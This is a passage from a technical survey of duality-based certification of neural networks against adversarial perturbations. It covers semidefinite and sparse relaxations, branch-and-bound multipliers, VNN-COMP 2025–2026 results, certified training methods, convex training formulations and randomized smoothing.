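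For the two-input network, this relaxation gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$ and so a margin of at least 0.09. That is well short of the true 0.5 but enough for a certificate, where the triangles gave −0.5. We can follow the argument by hand. Write $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Since $\max(0,a) = \tfrac12(a + |a|)$,

$$h_1 + h_2 = x_1 + \tfrac12\big(|a_1| + |a_2|\big),$$

and $(|a_1| + |a_2|)^2 \le 2(a_1^2 + a_2^2) = 4(x_1^2 + x_2^2) \le 8$. The squares account for something the triangles miss, which is that $a_1$ and $a_2$ can't both be close to 2.

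In the dual, each quadratic constraint gets a multiplier. The multipliers give a valid lower bound on the margin if subtracting the bound and the weighted constraints from the margin leaves a sum of squares. As with linear programs, multipliers that meet this condition but aren't optimal still give a valid, though weaker, bound.

A semidefinite relaxation isn't always tighter than a linear one, though. In the one-input example it admits a matrix with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 \approx 0.309$, so it can't prove a lower bound above −0.109, which is worse than the triangles' −0.05. Adding the triangles to it raises the bound to −0.05, which is no better than the triangles alone.

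The main drawback is the size of $P$, which has 826,255 distinct entries for a network with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons even with recent solvers and hardware, whereas bound propagation handles millions. The same relaxation also takes too much computation to use for finding the ranges of the hidden units, and loose ranges weaken the final bound in deep networks.

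### Cheaper ways to use squares and products

Two papers from late 2026 try to keep the benefit of the products without the full matrix.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, start from the triangles and add only selected products. They favour undecided units with a wide input range and a large influence on the margin. For each chosen product, they add four linear inequalities that follow from the ranges of its two factors, and they require its square to be at most the product of the variables that stand for the factors' squares. This is the condition for a two-by-two block of $P$ to have no negative eigenvalues.

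If all three relaxations share the same linear constraints, the new bound lies between the linear and semidefinite bounds, and selecting more products never loosens it. On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new bound certified more images than the linear program and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was orders of magnitude faster to compute than the full semidefinite program.

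The same paper also runs verifiers in a cascade from fast to slow, separately for each rival class instead of for the whole input. On that MNIST network, the cascade matched the certified accuracy of the semidefinite method and cut the average time by up to 86%.

Chiu and colleagues consider attackers who can change an input only by a limited Euclidean distance. Ordinary bound propagation does poorly against them because it encloses the possible inputs to each layer in a box. In 784 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the bounds have to hold for many points that no attacker can reach. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersected the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinate axes. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and such an ellipsoid drawn around a thin, tilted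 one can be far too large, so the new method keeps the tilted shape.

Doing so exactly would again require a large matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The researchers instead require scaled diagonal dominance, a stricter condition that is easier to check. This can weaken the bound but can't invalidate it, because it only rules out some of the valid proofs. A scaled diagonally dominant matrix is a sum of two-by-two blocks, each with no negative eigenvalues, so the two papers make much the same simplification. Maleki and colleagues apply it to the relaxed attack, and Chiu and colleagues apply it to the proof.

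On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the new method improved verified accuracy over the best existing methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound. All five were trained without a penalty that limits how fast the output can change. SDP-CROWN already worked well on networks trained with that penalty.

| Relaxation | What it ties together | Tightness | Cost and scale |
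|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | Nothing beyond each unit's own input and output | Loosest of the first three | Millions of neurons with bound propagation |
| Selected products | Chosen pairs of inputs and units | Between triangles and semidefinite | Orders of magnitude faster than semidefinite on a small MNIST network |
| Full semidefinite, with triangles | Every pair | Tightest of the first three | Prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons |
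| Tilted ellipsoids | The inputs of a whole layer, for Euclidean attacks | Large gains over SDP-CROWN on ordinary networks | Runs on graphics processors, tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |

### Multipliers for the splits

Branch and bound adds a constraint to each case, such as $x \ge 0$. A linear programming solver can handle this constraint directly, but CROWN's backward pass has no way to include it. Wang and colleagues include it by giving each split its own multiplier, $\beta \ge 0$.

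In the case $x \ge 0$ of the one-input example, the pass shows that the margin is at least $0.2 + x/2$. Minimising this over the whole ball gives −0.3 at $x = -1$, a point that the case excludes. Since $x$ isn't negative in this case, subtracting $\beta x$ can only lower the right side, so

$$m(x) \ge 0.2 + (0.5 - \beta)x \ge 0.2 - |0.5 - \beta|.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the bound is again −0.3. Any $\beta$ strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 certifies the case, and $\beta = 0.5$ gives the full 0.2. In the case $x \le 0$ the margin is 0.2 throughout, and $\beta = 0$ is best. As with $\alpha$, every allowed value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and a gradient search can adjust both kinds of multiplier together.

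The same multipliers dispose of impossible cases. Suppose a verifier splits on both units and reaches the case where the first is off and the second is on, which needs $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$. The margin formula for this case is $0.7 - x$, which is at least −0.3 on the ball. Giving both splits the multiplier $\beta$ adds

$$\beta x - \beta(x - 0.5) = 0.5\beta,$$

so the "bound" is $-0.3 + 0.5\beta$ and grows without limit. This is Farkas's lemma again: the multipliers prove that the case is empty.

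The finished certificate is a tree with a set of multipliers at every leaf, and it proves robustness if every leaf has a positive bound. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the leaves still holds for the whole ball. Given enough time, the method decides every case, but it may need many leaves. Chiu and colleagues note that both branching and cutting planes tend to become less effective as the radius grows, because more units become undecided and the triangles get larger.

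### What verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020, gives the best evidence of how well these verification methods work. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute and a time limit, and the tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 and no answer scores zero. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them.

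*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points and settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances. NeuralSAT, which learns from contradictions using a method taken from 3-SAT solvers, came second with 1,430.2 points.

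In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools in the competition, which had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, was close behind with 2,278.6 points.

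The overall share flatters the field a little. Nearly a third of the 2026 instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without them its share is 91%. The results for individual benchmarks say more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
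| VGG16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| ReLUSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 77.7% | 100% |

The instances change from year to year, so small differences between the columns mean little. Progress is clear over a longer period on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 hidden units. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a time limit of under two minutes per instance.

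Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 instances, and some of them let the attacker change a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's units decided. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled just 62.5% of the instances for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, at a radius of 1/255. (The organisers of that benchmark had removed the instances that simple methods could settle.)

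The relaxation gap depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. ReLUSplitter turns decided units into undecided ones without changing the network's outputs. For example, a unit whose input $a$ always lies between 1 and 3 just outputs $a$, which equals $2 + \max(0, a-2) - \max(0, 2-a)$. The new version has two undecided units. At $a = 2$, their triangle relaxations allow any output from 1.5 to 2.5, although the true output is 2.

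A deliberately simple entry in 2026 helps show how much the extra machinery recovers. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the instance. It has no branching and no cutting planes. These are the numbers of properties that each tool proved:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
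| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |
| Networks from certified training | 0 | 27 |

The triangle relaxation is nearly enough on the malware networks, but it accounts for well under half of the proofs on ACAS Xu. The zero for TinyImageNet overstates the difference, because that benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can certify. α,β-CROWN is also more carefully tuned and uses an exact solver on some small networks, so branching doesn't explain all of its advantage.

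The order of the splits and the ranges inside each case can still be improved. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a step that discards the parts of a case it has already settled and narrows the ranges of the hidden units in what is left. Narrower ranges also made the first split work in the one-input example. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that the new step cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

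The last row of the table is the most awkward for the field, because its networks were trained with methods meant to make certification easy. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 instances. For a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, it timed out on 14.3% of the images, more than twice the rate for a narrower network at the same radius. The wide network had higher accuracy on clean images (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). With this many timeouts, the results don't establish which of the two is more robust.

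## Can a network be trained so that its own dual bound is tight?

Training can change a network's weights until even a simple dual bound is close to the true worst case, whereas a verifier works with fixed weights and can only search for multipliers that tighten the bound.

The dual network turns the min-max problem of adversarial training into a single minimisation. For a training example $x_i$ and a rival class $j$, let $J_j(\theta, \alpha_i; x_i)$ be the dual network's lower bound on the margin. Then

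$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;\le\; \min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\, \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y_i} e^{-J_j(\theta,\alpha_i;\,x_i)}\Big).$$

Better multipliers raise the margin bound and so lower the certified loss, and the defender trains the weights to lower the same loss. Wong and Kolter set $\alpha$ by their rule, which leaves only the weights to train. The whole calculation, including the ranges of the hidden units, is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train them.

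Wherever training stops, the certified loss at the final weights is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the training examples. Unlike a low loss under attack, a low certified loss therefore guarantees that the network is robust on those examples.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* that the training problem remains non-convex in the weights. Take the margin $\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$ and two training inputs, 1 and −1, with the same label and a perturbation radius of 0.5. With weights $(1, -1)$, the margin is $|x|$, which is at least 0.5 within that radius of either input, and the certified loss is 0.47. The weights $(-1, 1)$ give the same function. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Gradient descent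 may therefore settle on poor weights, and a low certified loss doesn't prove that no other network has a lower one.

To see how training tightens a bound, let the bend at 0.5 in the earlier one-input network move to a trainable position $t$:

$$m(x) = 0.4 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-t), \qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the true minimum is 0.4, while the linear program proves only $0.4 - \tfrac12(1-t)$. At $t=0.5$ this is 0.15, as before. Training on the bound pushes $t$ up to 1, where the second unit is off throughout the ball and the bound is exact. The network was already this robust at this input, but the bound now proves the full 0.4. However, the network can no longer bend at 0.5, so accuracy may suffer on any other training example that relied on that bend.

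### Wong and Kolter's experiments

Wong and Kolter compared networks trained on clean images with networks trained on the dual bound. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, with a perturbation radius of 0.1 for both datasets.

| Dataset | Trained on | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean images | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
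| MNIST | Dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean images | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

An error bound of 100% is useless, since every classifier satisfies it. When each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the radius used in training, the MNIST network trained on the dual bound has a true worst-case error between 4.11% and 5.82% on the test images. The best earlier guarantee at this radius, from Raghunathan and colleagues, was an error of at most 35%. The per-pixel change that the method could certify for correctly classified images rose from around 0.007 to 0.1.

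The method raised clean error slightly on MNIST but more than doubled it on Fashion-MNIST. Training the MNIST network took five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, even though the network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

In practice, training on the loosest bound usually produces the best network, even though a tighter bound might be expected to do better. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains on the bounds from interval arithmetic, which were too wide to be useful on Wong and Kolter's random network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound at a radius of 0.3, and used each bound for certification as well. They scored each method's tightness on a normally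 trained network, with higher scores for methods that certify more images across a range of radii.

| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at undecided units only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with unit ranges from IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's rule | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP certified 29.0% of images and Wong and Kolter's rule certified 22.8%. Across four datasets, CROWN with IBP ranges was the only tighter bound that beat IBP, by 0.7 points on one Fashion-MNIST network.

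When training with a tighter bound gives worse results, the problem must lie in the search for weights. Suppose one bound is provably at least as tight as another on every network. The tighter bound then certifies at least as many images on the network that does best under the looser one, so with a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter bound could never do worse. Jovanović and colleagues can prove this ordering for only a few pairs of bounds. One pair is hBox and IBP, and hBox, the tighter of the two, still came out three points behind.

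They blame two properties of the tighter bounds. The first is that some of these bounds jump as the weights change. For example, suppose the margin is $1+\max(0, x+w)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a trainable weight $w$ near zero. Its true minimum is 1. When $w$ is slightly negative, CROWN uses the lower line $h \ge 0$ and proves a margin of 1. When $w$ is slightly positive, it switches to $h \ge x+w$ and proves a margin of only $w$, which is near zero. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

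The second property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we move the first layer's weights along a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in the distance moved. Wong and Kolter's rule contains the fraction $u/(u-\ell)$ at each undecided unit, and later layers multiply and add these fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree, in the worst case, is 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

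The network with the movable bend shows a simpler way for a sophisticated bound to train badly. At $t = 0.5$, IBP and Wong and Kolter's fixed rule both give a lower bound of −0.10 on the margin. IBP's bound is $t - 0.6$, so it rises to the exact value of 0.4 as training moves $t$ to 1. Wong and Kolter's bound is −0.10 for every $t$ between 0 and 1, so its gradient is zero and training on it doesn't move the bend.

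Jovanović and colleagues also varied the jumps deliberately. They widened IBP's intervals by a constant amount before each ReLU layer, then compared this with versions that widened them by less but made the bounds jump. At one setting, the version without jumps certified 73.4% of MNIST images. A tighter version with few jumps certified 78.3%, while one with many jumps averaged 24.9% and varied greatly between runs. This is good evidence that jumps can outweigh tightness, though the researchers say the importance of each property depends on the dataset and network.

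None of the modified bounds tested beat IBP, because fixing one property usually damaged another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) builds on the same diagnosis and proposes smoothing the loss so that gradient descent can use tight bounds.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

IBP has its own cost. To keep the intervals narrow, training restricts the network so strongly that clean accuracy falls. Most later methods therefore train on something between the attack's loss, which is too low, and IBP's loss, which is too high. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two:

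$$(1-a)\,L_{\text{attack}} + a\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

SABR uses an attack to find a damaging point and then runs IBP on a smaller box around it. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest.

These mixtures are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds. If the attack's loss is 0.5, the true worst-case loss is 0.6 and IBP's loss is 5, then a weight of $a = 0.02$ on IBP's loss gives 0.59, which is below the true worst case. The training loss therefore can't certify robustness, and the guarantee has to come from a verifier after training. Branch and bound can remove much of the looseness in IBP's bounds, so the network only has to be easy enough for a strong verifier to certify.

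Melis and colleagues replace the attack's loss with distillation. They first train a teacher network by adversarial training, then train a student network to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones. A small IBP term keeps the student certifiable. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival class 0.1, the target margin is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$.

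The weight of the IBP term needs to be set carefully. As Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Melis and colleagues also provide the most useful comparison with ordinary adversarial training, because teacher and student share a seven-layer design. The table adds the networks Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP 2026, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. A dash marks a figure that neither source gives.

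| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | – | 64.41% |
| 2/255 | Distillation with IBP | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Kaulen's network | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
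| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | – | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | – | 35.41% |
| 8/255 | Distillation with IBP | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | Kaulen's network | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

Combining attacks with bounds in training has helped considerably at the small radius of 2/255, where certified accuracy is now ten points above plain IBP and clean accuracy is 16 points above it. At 8/255, the newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy, while certified accuracy for ReLU networks has barely changed. SortNet reaches higher certified accuracy at 8/255 with an architecture that limits how fast its output can change, but it has no such advantage at 2/255, where it certifies only 56.94%.

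At 8/255 a certificate costs 16 to 20 points of clean accuracy, but the loss of actual robustness may be small. The adversarially trained network is robust on at most 41.99% of images and SortNet on at least 40.39%, so SortNet gives up at most 1.6 points of robust accuracy against this particular network. (Larger adversarially trained networks do better under attack, again without certificates.)

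### When training has an exact convex form

None of these methods can show that the trained network is the best available. For one kind of network, duality can. Let a network with a single hidden layer compute

$$f(x) = \sum_j c_j \max(0, w_j^\top x),$$

and let training add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j (\|w_j\|_2^2 + c_j^2)$ to the loss. For now there is no attacker.

Suppose the training inputs are 1 and −1 again, the target output is 1 at both, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-\text{output})^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. A hidden unit with a positive weight is on at 1 and off at −1, and a unit with a negative weight does the reverse. The output at 1 is therefore $p$, the sum of $c_jw_j$ over the units with positive weights, and the output at −1 is $q$, the sum of $c_j|w_j|$ over the others. For a given product $c_jw_j$, the penalty is lowest when $c_j$ and $w_j$ have the same size, and it then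 equals $0.1\,|c_jw_j|$. Training becomes

$$\min_{p,\,q}\; \tfrac12(1-p)^2 + \tfrac12(1-q)^2 + 0.1\big(|p| + |q|\big),$$

which is convex. The two weight settings that differed only by a swap are now a single point. The minimum is 0.19, at $p = q = 0.9$.

A dual argument proves that no network of this form can get below 0.19, however many hidden units it has. For every $p$, $\tfrac12(1-p)^2 \ge 0.1(1-p) - 0.005$. Adding $0.1|p| \ge 0.1p$ shows that the terms in $p$ sum to at least 0.095, and the same holds for the terms in $q$.

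Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen proved in 2020 that the same trick works for any dataset and any convex loss. Put the $n$ training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$. A hidden unit is on for some rows and off for others, and only finitely many on-off patterns are possible. Write pattern $i$ as a diagonal matrix $D_i$ of ones and zeros, and let $P$ be the number of patterns. Each pattern gets one vector $v_i$ for units with positive output weights and another, $v_i'$, for units with negative ones. The convex program is

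$$\min_{v,\,v'}\; \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i - v_i'),\; y\Big) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|_2 + \|v_i'\|_2\big),$$

subject to $(2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge 0$ and the same for $v_i'$, which ensures that each vector really produces its pattern. If the network has enough hidden units, and $n+1$ always suffice, this program, its dual and the original training problem have the same optimum. A dual solution then bounds the training objective of every network of this form, much as an attack strategy bounded the risk of every classifier.

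The trouble is the number of patterns, for which Bai and colleagues give a bound that grows exponentially with the rank of the data matrix. The bound is 11,239 for 40 points in a plane and, if the data matrix has full rank, about $10^{156}$ for 600 images described by 147 numbers each. In *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever avoid listing patterns by using a different convex program for networks of infinite width, but solving that program is still NP-hard. They relax it to a semidefinite program, which can be solved in polynomial time but is no longer exact.

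In practice, researchers sample a few patterns at random and solve the smaller problem. Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, one more random pattern would probably not lower the loss. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly bound the distance from the true optimum.

A network with a nearly perfect training loss can still do poorly on new images. Bai and colleagues sampled 24 patterns to tell 2s from 8s in 11,809 MNIST images. A standard solver reduced the training loss to 1.1 in about four hours, while gradient descent reached 422 in 74 seconds. But the solver's network classified only 71.0% of test images correctly, compared with 98.9% for the network trained by gradient descent. Their own algorithm, stopped after ten steps, matched gradient descent in 13 minutes.

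### Adding the attacker

With an attacker, a perturbation may switch hidden units on or off and so change the patterns. Bai and colleagues rule this out. They require

$$(2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

and the same for $v_i'$, so that every unit keeps its pattern when any training input moves within its ball. No unit is undecided, the network is linear inside each ball, and the formula for a linear model gives the worst case exactly. For two classes and the hinge loss, the whole problem is then convex. But it excludes networks whose units do switch inside a ball, some of which may be better, so its optimum is only an upper bound on that of true adversarial training.

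The test used 600 CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and ships, each shrunk to 147 numbers. With 36 sampled patterns and at most 72 hidden units, the method beat adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. It also beat training on Wong and Kolter's bound, which reached 58.65% accuracy under attack.

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, remove the gap by changing the activation. They replace the ReLU with the quadratic $0.09z^2 + 0.5z + 0.47$, which roughly follows it. The network's output is then a quadratic function of the perturbation, and for a quadratic inside a Euclidean ball a single multiplier always gives the exact worst case, even if the quadratic isn't convex. For example, suppose the margin is $1.2 + 0.5\delta - 0.5\delta^2$ with $|\delta| \le 1$. It equals

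$$0.2 + 0.75(1-\delta^2) + 0.25(\delta+1)^2,$$

and the last two terms are never negative, so the margin is at least 0.2. It reaches 0.2 at $\delta = -1$. The multiplier here is 0.75.

Combining this with a convex form of training for such networks gives a semidefinite program with exactly the same optimum as adversarial training, provided the hidden layer is wide enough; $2(d+1)$ units always suffice for $d$ inputs. The theorem applies to binary classification with hidden weights of length one and a penalty on the size of the output weights. Under these conditions, the solution comes with a proof of its worst-case loss on every training example and a proof that no other such network has a lower training objective.

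Kuelbs and colleagues solved the program to high precision for two small datasets, one medical and one radar. On the breast cancer data, ordinary and robust convex training both reached 99.3% clean accuracy. Under the largest attack, accuracy fell to 15.0% with ordinary training and 76.4% with robust training. The attack used only a single step, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower for both.

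The CIFAR-10 experiment kept the early layers of a trained ResNet-18 and retrained only the last two, using gradient descent and 500 sampled patterns for the ReLU version. Accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 17.0% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. This does not certify robustness to changes in the image, because the ball in the training problem surrounds the features that the early layers compute, and a small change to the pixels can move those features a long way. The attack seems weak, since accuracy was 17.0% before retraining and a strong attack usually reduces a normally trained network's accuracy to nearly zero at this radius.

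Both constructions fail when the network has a second hidden layer. With one hidden layer, a unit's pattern depends only on its own weights and the fixed training data, and we can merge its input and output weights into one vector. In a second hidden layer, the inputs change whenever the first layer's weights do, and many units share those weights, so this merging fails. With quadratic activations, a second hidden layer makes the output a polynomial of degree four in the perturbation, so one multiplier is no longer enough. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists exact convex forms of ordinary training for some convolutional networks, transformers and deeper networks, each with its own penalty on the weights. For adversarial training, Kuelbs and colleagues leave deeper architectures to future work.

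## Can duality certify a network without using its internal structure?

The certificates for trained networks discussed so far are all computed from the weights layer by layer, and most of them lose accuracy at undecided units. Two other constructions treat the network as a single function. The attacker's problem is then linear over functions or probability distributions, however non-linear the network is. The first construction certifies a modified model, and the second bounds an average loss instead of a single prediction.

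### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a vote. To classify $x$, one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, records the answer of $f$, and repeats with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb P\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

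Earlier papers had proved loose guarantees for this vote, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight one. Although the vote involves noise, $g$ is a fixed function, so its guarantee, unlike the guarantee for a mixed strategy, doesn't depend on hiding a choice of model.

Suppose class A gets a share $p$ of the votes at $x$. An attacker who moves the image to $x+\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy images with it. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change.

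### The worst function with the same votes

Let $h(z)$ be 1 if $f$ predicts class A at $z$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_\delta$ be the probability densities of the two clouds. If we know nothing about $f$ except its vote share, the lowest possible share after the attack is the optimum of

$$\text{minimise } \int h(z)\,\pi_\delta(z)\,dz \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int h(z)\,\pi_0(z)\,dz = p, \quad 0 \le h(z) \le 1.$$

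This is a linear program with one unknown, $h(z)$, for every possible input $z$. A version with four inputs is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the clean image is at 0 on a line, the noise moves it by −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the attacker shifts it by 1. Class A has 90% of the votes.

| Noisy input $z$ | Clean probability | Probability after the attack | Ratio | Worst $h(z)$ |
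|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | ½ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | ¼ | ½ | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | ¼ | infinite | 0 |

The worst function assigns inputs to class A in order of the ratio, starting with those that matter least after the attack, until class A has 90% of the votes. After the attack, class A keeps $\tfrac14 + 0.6\times\tfrac12 = 0.55$ of the votes. This is still a majority, so the attack doesn't change the answer of any function with this initial vote share.

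The dual has a single multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, for the vote-share constraint. For any $h$ that satisfies the constraints,

$$\int h\,\pi_\delta \;=\; \lambda p - \int h\,(\lambda\pi_0 - \pi_\delta) \;\ge\; \lambda p - \int \max(0,\, \lambda\pi_0 - \pi_\delta).$$

In the example, $\lambda = 1$ gives a lower bound of 0.40 on the share, $\lambda = 2$ gives 0.55 and $\lambda = 3$ gives 0.45. All three bounds are valid, but only the one from $\lambda = 2$ is high enough to certify the input.

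The inequality is tight if $h$ is 1 where $\pi_\delta/\pi_0$ is below $\lambda$ and 0 where it is above. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart uses the same kind of threshold. Cohen and colleagues proved their result with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result from the Lagrangian dual and proves that there is no duality gap.

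For Gaussian noise the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi_\delta(z)}{\pi_0(z)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^\top(z-x) - \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst function therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. To give class A a share $p$ of the clean votes, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ towards it, and so

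$$\mathbb P\big[f(x+\delta+\eta) = \text{A}\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The right side is above one half exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 61% of the votes.

This formula covers the worst case, in which one rival class gets all the other votes, $1-p$. If the runner-up has a smaller share $p_B$, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. With $p_B = 0.04$, the radius rises to 0.76.

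No method that knows only the vote shares can certify a larger radius, because the function with the flat boundary has the same shares and changes its answer just beyond that radius. For a linear classifier, the radius is exact. The 784-pixel classifier from the first section, with a margin of 0.5 and weights of length 0.28, has its boundary at a distance of 1.79, and smoothing certifies exactly that distance if we know $p$ exactly. A neural network usually has a more complicated boundary, so its smoothed version may be more robust than the certificate shows. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues point out in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the whole certified region can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible one. They enlarge the certified region without changing the smoothing.

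### Other kinds of noise

The same dual works for other noise distributions. Zhang and colleagues use it to recover the known result for Laplace noise of scale $b$, against an attacker who is limited in the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The certified radius is $-b\log(2(1-p))$, or $1.61b$ for $p = 0.9$.

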